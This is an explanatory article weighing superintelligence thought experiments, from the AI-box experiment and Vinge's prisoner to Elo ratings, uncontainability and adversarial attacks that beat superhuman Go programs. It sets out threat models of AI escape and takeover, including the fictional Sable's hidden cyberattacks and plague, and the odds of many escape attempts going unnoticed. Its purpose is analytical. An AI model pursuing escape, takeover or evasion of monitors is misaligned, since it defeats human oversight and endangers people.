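# Thought experiments about superintelligence and the size of capability gaps

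## What these thought experiments try to show

Thought experiments about superintelligence are imagined cases in which a mind far more capable than any human pursues some aim, usually while people try to prevent it. In one well-known case, the mind is a computer program whose only way out of confinement is to talk to its guard. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use such cases to argue that such a mind could persuade people, or reach its goals, in ways nobody foresaw, and that most people underestimate how wide the gap between it and humans could be. Critics think the cases mislead. The dispute is hard to follow unless the claims in each story are separated, because one story often involves several, and evidence for one may not support another.

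A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with other people and showing good judgement. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A chess program doesn't qualify either, because it outperforms people only within a narrow domain, as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out. As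 of December 2026, no existing system qualifies, since AI systems outperform human experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but not in all.

A capability gap is the difference in ability between two agents, in one task or across many. The distinction matters because a chess engine is far better than a grandmaster at chess but worse at almost everything else.

### Where the stories come from

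The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, began the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected such a machine within the twentieth century and thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, doubted that it would be docile. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. From 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky,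 a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the argument into role-plays and fiction. In the AI-box experiment, he played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. His later story *That Alien Message* is about a civilisation that thinks far faster than the beings outside its world. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), it became a best-seller and argued that true AI might pose a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In the book's online supplement, under the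 heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they describe human extinction as the most likely outcome of a rush to smarter-than-human AI, but deny that the title expresses complete certainty.

### Thought experiments and scenarios

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test or support a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives an example from the Roman poet Lucretius, who wanted to show that space is infinite. He imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge stopped it, and that thing must itself be in space. Either way there is more space, so space has no end. The argument is persuasive but wrong, because a space can be finite without having an edge. A circle is a one-dimensional example, since its length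 is finite but an ant walking along it never reaches an end. Lucretius relied on a false assumption that he had no particular reason to notice, and readers of stories about superintelligence risk doing the same.

A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, which its author may offer as an illustration or a forecast. Climate scientists use the word more narrowly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, and readers often have to work out whether an author expects the events to happen or only thinks they could.

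*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and gives three scenarios based on *k*, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. If *k* is below one for AI self-improvement, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If *k* is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. If *k* is far above one, the first AI to pass the threshold rewrites its own software, buys or steals computing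 hardware, works out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules it needs to build its own factories.

Yudkowsky warned that each of these stories brings in many auxiliary assumptions. The last story, for example, assumes that laboratories would fill the order and that the molecules would work when they arrived. These are claims about business practice and biochemistry, whereas a high return on self-improvement is a claim about *k*. Someone could accept the claim about *k* and doubt the other two.

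### Four separate claims

Writers use the stories in support of four claims:

1. Minds far above the human level are possible.
2. People underestimate how far above it such minds could be.
3. Nobody could foresee the methods that such a mind would use.
4. Such a mind would therefore get its way, even against opponents with more resources.

All four appear in Vinge's essay, each with its own argument. On possibility, he sees little doubt that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can build a better one shortly afterwards. On how far above, he complains that most speculation pictures a human-like mind running at high speed, which he calls "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight.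 On foresight, he reports that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

To support the claim that a superintelligence could get its way, Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He says that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. A year for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the captors, so the prisoner would have a very long time to think about each message but would receive very few.

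Vinge's prisoner is an ordinary human mind that runs faster. If the case works, speed alone is enough for escape, and the fourth claim could be true even if nothing like strong superhumanity can exist. The dog example suggests that minds can differ enormously in kind, but it has no bearing on whether the abler mind would win a conflict. The conclusion of the fourth claim also doesn't follow from unpredictability alone, since a beginner's chess moves are hard to predict too, and the beginner still loses.

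Some people accept the first claim and reject the last, including Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who writes the site Idle Words. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), he grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution produced the cheetah but had no direct path to the motorcycle, and there may likewise be minds vastly smarter than ours that evolution could never reach. Nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. He then asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed and still alive at the time, would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could study feline motivation for the rest of his career and still not get an unwilling cat to go in. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would be in the same position, with an overwhelming advantage in intelligence but unable to use physical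 force.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that an internet connection makes up for having no hands. Software can already trade shares, send email and rent computing power, and an AI could hire someone to deal with a reluctant cat. The response also argues that people differ from cats in the respect that matters, because people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so words alone can persuade, hire or blackmail them. This is a good reply to Cegłowski's cat example because it establishes that a bodiless mind would have ways of acting on the world, which the example had seemed to exclude. It does not establish how often those ways would be enough against people who were trying to stop it.

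Others reach the same combination of views for different reasons. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and raw materials, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had "no doubt" that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain, The Decoder reported. But he expected humans to stay in charge, because he thought the urge to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence and machines need not have it. *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he still held that view in March 2025. His objection concerns what a superintelligence would want, so someone could accept it and still believe that a superintelligence that did want to take control would succeed.

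### A gap with a number on it: the Elo rating

For most abilities nobody has a good unit in which to express a capability gap. Chess is an exception, and arguments about superintelligence return to it often. The Elo rating, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, is a number fitted to game results, so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The prediction is

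$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{opponent's rating} - \text{own rating})/400}}$$

For a player rated 400 points below the opponent, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09 points a game. The stronger player's expected score is about 0.91, ten times as high.

| Player's rating compared with the opponent's | Expected points per game |
|---|---|
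| Equal | 0.50 |
| 100 below | 0.36 |
| 200 below | 0.24 |
| 400 below | 0.09 |
| 800 below | 0.01 |

The 400 is a convention. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, according to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), and Arpad Elo, who devised the system, chose the scale so that a player one class higher would score about 75% (the formula gives 76%). The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating of 2,800 therefore has meaning only relative to the other players whose games fixed the scale.

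After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, *K*, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With *K* at 10, the value for experienced top players, a win against someone rated 400 points higher adds about 9 points, and a loss subtracts about 1.

The formula gives an average score and does not separate wins from draws. An expected score of 0.09 could mean 9 wins in 100 games with no draws, or 18 draws with no wins. The formula also leaves out the advantage of moving first. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Arthur Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or more and put that advantage at about 35 rating points. He found the formula otherwise largely accurate, though the weaker player did somewhat better than predicted, a small error that grew with the rating gap. In nearly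 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2,900, the weaker engine did somewhat worse than predicted.

Human play also provides the least evidence about large rating gaps, because top players rarely enter open tournaments where they could meet much weaker opponents. The bottom row of the table therefore relies more on the formula and less on actual games than the rows above it. Even a rating difference that is well supported by games predicts only the score, and two players with the same rating may win in completely different ways.

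## Predicting who will win without predicting how

Chess ratings predict who will probably win a game, but not the moves. Many arguments about superintelligence similarly conclude that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable machine, but not how. Being able to predict an outcome but not the actions that lead to it is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge, who ran into the problem as a novelist. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius, but has to think of the genius's plans before writing them out.

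Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions but able to predict something about the result. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an explanatory website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have foreseen all its moves. But they had written it to steer towards winning positions, so they knew its moves would be aimed at winning.

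Suppose a novice faces Deep Blue in a position with 30 legal moves and has no idea which one it will choose. She gives each move a probability of 1/30, or about 3%. Her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that things she rates at 3% happen about 3% of the time, since Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 30. If she does the same for 40 turns, her chance of naming every move correctly is (1/30)<sup>40</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>59</sup>. She nevertheless puts over 99% on losing, and she is right to. (For a rating gap of 1,200 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about 0.001 points a game.)

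### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The novice's forecast of the result doesn't come from her forecasts of the moves. Arbital's article shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the novice would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Her forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs. But if she gives every legal move a probability of 1/30, RandomBlue is equally likely to make any of them, and even a novice should beat it.

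Someone with unlimited computing power could not hold both views. They could multiply the probabilities of the moves in each possible game to get the probability of that game, and use these to calculate the probability of each result, so they would have to give both programs the same chance of winning. The novice can't do that calculation, and she can't work out which of the 30 moves is strongest. She knows that Deep Blue chooses moves for their chance of winning, but she can use this only to forecast the result, not to better predict the next move.

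The two programs also differ in what a surprising move should tell her. Suppose she has learned enough to have opinions and expects move *x*, but her opponent plays *z*. Deep Blue plays *z* only if

$$EU[z] > EU[y] \quad \text{for every other legal move } y$$

where *EU*[*z*] is Deep Blue's estimate of how good its prospects are after *z*. Perhaps *x* was worse than she thought. But *z* also had to beat all the other moves, so the likelier explanation is that *z* is stronger than she realised, and she should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays *z*, the random draw has probably landed on a bad move, and she should expect to win sooner.

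An opponent's surprising move is bad news only if there is already good reason to think the opponent chooses well. Deep Blue's results in chess provide that reason. No superintelligence has a record of results, so any reason to think one would choose well has to come from an argument.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares reason in this way about a conflict between people and AI. According to AI Frontiers, they distinguish "hard calls", such as which strategy a superintelligence would use, from "easy calls", such as who would win. They compare the easy call with knowing that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat any human. In steps, the argument is:

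1. The agent has a goal.
2. It is more able than its opponents in the domain where it pursues that goal.
3. In that domain, greater ability reliably brings success.
4. So it will probably succeed, and probably by means that its opponents did not foresee.

In chess, one side wins only if the other loses. Outside chess, an agent can sometimes achieve its goal without anyone else losing, so to conclude from the argument that people would lose something, we must also assume that the agent's goal conflicts with what they want.

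Deep Blue satisfies the first premise because people wrote its goal into it. Nobody writes goals into current AI systems in that way. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, but that its wants will be "practically impossible to predict". This makes their case harder to make than the novice's, because she could predict the result only by knowing that Deep Blue was trying to checkmate her.

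Arbital replies that some intermediate aims are easier to guess than final ones. If explorers found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it was built to move electrical energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for. An AI with an unknown goal would likewise probably want energy and materials. This forecast is weaker than the one about chess because it implies human defeat only if the AI takes resources that people need and they can't stop it.

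The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, although "nearly all cognitive tasks" leaves room for exceptions. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In chess, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and everyone knows what counts as winning. Millions of games have shown how reliably the stronger player wins. Outside chess, there is much less evidence for predicting the winner. Critics conclude that the comparison with Stockfish proves little, but Yudkowsky thinks the lack of fixed rules makes the weaker side's position worse.

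### Strategies that the weaker side cannot survey

Yudkowsky (2015) names this problem in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent uncontainable in some domain, relative to us, when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because she can't imagine every move it might play, but it is easy to contain in the wider world, because she knows it won't knock the board over.

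A program can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. A fuller version of the article, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a program could constantly surprise people by searching possibilities they find hard to think about, even if it were less competent than they are overall. Being smarter isn't always enough, either. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person can also play perfectly.

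The domain's "richness" matters, and *Rich domain* gives two conditions for it: the possibilities are too numerous and irregular for us to find all the best strategies by searching, and we don't know enough about how the domain works to rule much out. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Chess meets the first but not the second, because the rules specify exactly what each piece can do. Chess between two people in a room meets both. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the extra moves that a person who had studied only the rules of chess would not foresee, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, and switching the pieces while they look away.

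In the strongest form of uncontainability, people could see the winning strategy in advance and still not recognise it. Suppose somebody showed a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they could not tell that the sketch was a better plan. An air conditioner lets a fluid evaporate indoors, which absorbs heat, and compresses it outdoors, which releases the heat, and they did not know that fluids behave this way. *Strong uncontainability* makes the same comparison with the tenth century and suggests that nobody then could have checked the best solutions we now have to most practical problems. It adds that no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, since tic-tac-toe stays containable whoever plays it, at least if there is no human opponent to manipulate.

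This is a good argument that a superintelligence's methods would surprise people, but a much weaker one that they would work. A domain counts as rich partly because of what people don't know about it, and not knowing whether a winning strategy exists is different from having evidence that one does. The difference hardly matters for designing safeguards. *Rich domain* recommends assuming that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in the reasoning behind a safety measure. That is a prudent assumption for design, but it is not a prediction that the safety measure will be defeated.

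The air conditioner example may also overstate how much could still surprise us today. Medieval builders knew almost none of the relevant physics, whereas modern physicists know enough to rule out a refrigerator that uses no energy, whoever designs it. More surprises probably remain in biology, software and how people respond to persuasion, where nobody has comparably firm laws.

### The Aztecs and the cavalry regiment

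Yudkowsky and Soares also support the third premise with historical analogies, including the arrival of Spanish ships and guns among the Aztecs. An Aztec who had never seen a gun could not have worked out what it did, even by reasoning carefully about spears. But the ships were some evidence that the strangers knew how to do other things the Aztecs could not, so a general worry would have been justified even without the details. That part of the analogy transfers to AI, and so does the outcome. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521.

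The Spaniards were not smarter than the Aztecs, though. They brought tools that Europe and Asia had developed over centuries, whereas a new AI would start with the technology people already have and would have to invent anything better while operating among them. Guns alone did not decide the war, either. Smallpox killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other rival states fought on the Spanish side. In June 1520, before the Spaniards had the full benefit of either, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men.

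When Cortés returned, he used warships on a mountain lake, which the defenders would have found hard to foresee. Workers cut the timber in the forests of Tlaxcala, carried it about 60 miles overland and assembled the ships near the shore, which took eight months. Both sides of the argument about AI can use this example, because the newcomers won partly through a surprising use of knowledge that only they had, but they also needed a huge local workforce and eight months in which nobody stopped them. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares more if an AI could recruit people as Cortés did than if it would have to act alone.

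Kraus quotes another of their comparisons, "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The modern side would certainly win, but it already has its tanks and aircraft, and critics doubt that an AI could get the equivalent before anyone intervened. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use simulations, extract more from existing data and spend its first experiments on building faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but thinks that something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately above human level.

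In both cases, the side with better technology won, but better technology does not guarantee victory in every battle. In January 1879, at Isandlwana in southern Africa, a Zulu army armed mainly with spears destroyed a British force that had modern rifles. Britain's better technology gave it the means to recover from the defeat, and it won the war six months later. These examples don't show whether a rogue AI could recover from a defeat.

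### When the stronger player loses

In some tasks, greater ability also stops helping. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become a couple of centimetres, about the size of a disk. No intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond that point, because nobody can measure its starting position more finely than an atom. A superintelligence could still choose plans that do not depend on such predictions, or tilt the table to steer the ball. Chaos would therefore limit what it could achieve only where success requires predicting a chaotic system.

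The board game Go poses a more serious problem for the third premise. Players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Go has fixed rules and clear winners, so it should suit the premise about as well as chess does. The strongest publicly available program in 2022 was KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

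Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this trick and trained again. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

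The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo already plays well above human level at that setting. At 10 million visits, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. But the attacker lost to human amateurs, and its skill was almost entirely in beating programs like KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

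People could use the attacker's method too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

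KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table gives the results for attackers trained or retrained against each defence.

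| Defending program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
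| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research team, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The two rows for the nine-round defence involve different attackers, and the one that won 81% at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried failed against a freshly trained attacker, usually through another version of the ring. People can easily teach a beginner to avoid the ring. The team also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

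A Go novice in 2021 would have been right to be over 99% confident of losing to KataGo. But a strategy that a skilled human could learn would already have beaten it in most games. The forecast was reliable for ordinary opponents but wrong for one that had prepared specifically for KataGo, so the premise that greater ability reliably brings success has to specify the opponents. If we call the prepared opponent more able just because it won, the premise becomes true by definition and can't be used to predict who will win.

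Defenders of the argument have good replies. The frozen copy of KataGo never learned from its losses, while a superintelligence might notice a trick after falling for it once. The attacker could lose any number of practice games without harm, but people might not survive a failed attempt against a superintelligence. KataGo could only place stones or pass, so it could not interfere with the people studying it.

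The first two replies are weaker when the AI has not yet escaped. Its developers can freeze copies of it and test attacks on them as often as they like, which is about the same access Wang's team had. They would still need to find a weakness that the working system shares with the frozen copies and could not repair. The Go results show that a system far above human level can keep such weaknesses even after its developers know about them, but not that every such system has them.

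### What would count against "it would find a way"

Someone who accepts the argument can answer any proposed safeguard with "it would find a way". Giving the same answer for a locked door, an isolated computer and a team of guards ignores the differences between them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts how future superintelligences will behave but nothing testable about earlier systems. They mainly criticise the claim that AI systems will have alien motives, but the same test applies to claims about what an AI could do.

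Vingean uncertainty passes it in chess. It predicts that the stronger program will win, and that its surprising moves will tend to leave it better off than observers expected. Either prediction could have failed. Outside games, "it would find a way" can be made testable by asking how many ways there are, how often each works and what happens after a failure. If an AI has *n* independent ways to escape and each works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is

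$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an AI can try 60 ways to escape, each with a 5% chance of working, and its failures go unnoticed, it has about a 95% chance of escaping, even though any particular plan would probably fail. But if people notice the first failure and shut the AI down, it gets only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success.

Kraus's objections to the book are largely about its story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague Sable releases. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI that capable. He suggests that cheaper AI models could watch for signs of malice, and that tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make several of Sable's steps harder. The best reply is that a more capable AI would also be better at judging which attempts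 people would notice. This is plausible, and researchers can test it by giving AI systems of increasing ability the same task against the same defenders and recording how often they succeed and how often they are caught. If success stopped rising with ability, that would count against the third premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such tests can settle much, because an AI that is safe to test is by definition one that can't yet kill everybody. Kraus sees no good reason to expect a sharp divide between such AIs and ones that could, and Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either.

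In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier objects that Yudkowsky draws the same conclusions now, when companies train AI on human writing, as he did in 2006, when he expected programmers to build it by hand. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". An unchanged conclusion is not always a fault, since a stronger chess program should beat a weaker one whether people wrote its rules or it learned them. But that defence works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on how an AI is made. In that case, as Collier points out, facts about how companies train AI can't support the conclusion either, yet the book uses them as support.

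## Whether minds can be ranked as more or less able

A forecast that the more able side will win assumes that one side is more able overall. Some people reject this assumption because they think intelligence consists of many skills and every mind is better at some and worse at others, so "far more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Yudkowsky argues against this view in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025). Much of it is about chess, where ratings and results can be used to check who is right.

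### Mr. Humman's 40%

Mr. Humman is a 52-year-old amateur chess player in the small town of Skewers, Washington, who believes he is in the game's "top tier". He thinks that anyone who has learned the key ideas of chess belongs to this tier, and that its members differ only in style. Most of the town considers Mr. Neumann a stronger player, and Humman has not played him for years. When Mr. Assi, an International Master, visits the town, a young woman called Tessa asks Humman how he rates his chances against him, and Humman says 40%.

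Tessa looks up what that implies. Players need a rating of 2,400 to become International Masters, and she tells him that a 40% chance against such a player takes a rating of 2,330. The Elo formula confirms her figure. If *r* is Humman's rating and his expected score is 0.4, then

$$10^{(2400 - r)/400} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5, \qquad 2400 - r = 400 \log_{10} 1.5 \approx 70$$

Humman's rating is never stated. Tom Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives a strong club player's rating as about 1,800. A player with that rating could expect to score about 3 points in 100 games against Assi.

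Tessa then offers Humman a bet at three to one. If his 40% estimate of his chance of winning is right, he would gain an average of 60 cents for every dollar he staked (0.4 × $3 − 0.6 × $1). Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes so that a gambler's money grows as fast as possible over many bets, he should stake 20% of everything he owns. He refuses because he sees no sense in betting on a game he will probably lose. This is bad reasoning about odds, and it suggests that he doesn't believe his estimate enough to act on it.

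Humman loses the chess game to Assi, who is playing two other people and editing an essay at the same time. Assi leaves most of Humman's mistakes unpunished so that the game lasts long enough to teach Humman something. Humman thinks the game was close until he lost his last rook. Assi's speed impresses him, but he can't imagine how Assi's moves could be better than his own.

The story's best argument that people underestimate capability gaps is that judging a chess move takes much the same skill as finding it, so a weak player watching a strong one sees little beyond the speed and the result. This may also explain why, as Vinge complained, most speculation pictures a human-like mind running fast. But because the story's character is invented, it can't show how common the mistake is. Chess players can also correct the mistake by looking up a rating, which people judging an AI can't do.

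Humman later applies the same reasoning to AI. He says that any species with language and abstract thought has reached the top tier of intelligence, so nothing could be truly smarter than he is. Tessa replies that most arguments of this kind would also prove that a human is no smarter than a squirrel. The story ends when robots the size of mosquitoes kill them both.

### When one number is a fair summary

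Humman's first argument is that no single number can describe a chess player. One player is good at forks, in which a piece attacks two others at once, and another at building solid pawn positions. This is true, but the Elo system doesn't require players to have a single underlying quality, only that results are mostly transitive. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

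The formula also predicts how well A should score against C from their results against B. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, each gap is about 200 points, so A should be 400 points above C and score about 91%. That prediction could easily have failed, as it does in rock-paper-scissors when one player always picks rock, one paper and one scissors. Each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so all three end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest between every pair. Berg's check of the formula found that chess is much closer to the transitive case.

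Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that most games people enjoy combine levels of skill with styles that beat one another in circles. They pictured such a game as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the variety of these styles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, widest at middling skill, and narrow again towards perfect play.

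"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tests this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the video game StarCraft II. For most of them, the researchers made about 1,000 artificial players by varying how far ahead a search program looked and which random choices it made, including some players that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer came from a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of players that no single player can beat on average. They removed the players in that mixture, found the equilibrium of those remaining, and repeated this until no players were left. In a perfectly transitive game, every layer would contain one player, while in rock-paper-scissors all three strategies would share a layer. In the real games, the layers were largest in the middle.

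The same researchers proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In their construction, each strategy encodes an identifying number in its early stones, reads its opponent's number from the opponent's stones, and looks up in a table whether it should win or lose. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof shows what the rules permit but is little evidence about real opponents.

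Games between humans show the same pattern. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used over a billion records from two online chess servers. Cycles were most frequent around the most common ratings, 1,300 to 1,700, and became rarer above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

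Differences of style therefore matter most among middling players, probably including Humman, and less as players get better, which is roughly the opposite of what he thinks. They also matter mainly between players of similar strength. One reader of the story pointed out that if we pick two players at random, the difference in skill will usually decide the game. The reader expected style to matter again in matches between champions, who are nearly equal, and noted that different people lead in slow and fast chess.

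The Go program KataGo shows that a player can be far above human level without being in the narrow part of the spinning top. KataGo beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat the program that Wang and colleagues trained to attack it, and that program beats KataGo. This cycle fits the spinning-top picture if KataGo was still far from perfect play. A superintelligence could also be far above human level and still be part of such a cycle.

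Some games don't have this spinning-top shape. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so good players have to choose unpredictably, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that the layers kept growing as skill increased. They remark that theorists' games like Blotto often lack the spinning-top shape, whereas the games people play for enjoyment are popular partly because practice helps players win. Real conflicts weren't selected for that property, and some are a little like Blotto. The defenders of a computer network, for instance, have to spread limited attention over many possible entry points. With equal armies, a commander who mixes divisions in the right proportions breaks even on average against any opponent, however intelligent, but one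 who mixes badly gives a cleverer opponent a pattern to exploit.

### Whether one move can simply be better

Tessa has her own explanation of why ratings work. She imagines comparing the moves that Humman and Neumann would probably make in every chess position. For each one she draws an arrow towards the player with the better move, with a longer arrow for a larger difference. Perhaps 90% of the arrows point towards Neumann, and the rating gap summarises all the arrows.

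A reader who agreed with her conclusion called this explanation "bogus" because it assumes that one move is better than another whoever the opponent is. A knight move might work well against cautious players and badly against aggressive ones, so whether it was the better move would depend on the opponent. The reader thought the minimax theorem gave a better foundation. It implies that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Other strategies may beat each other in a cycle, but none of them beats that one on average.

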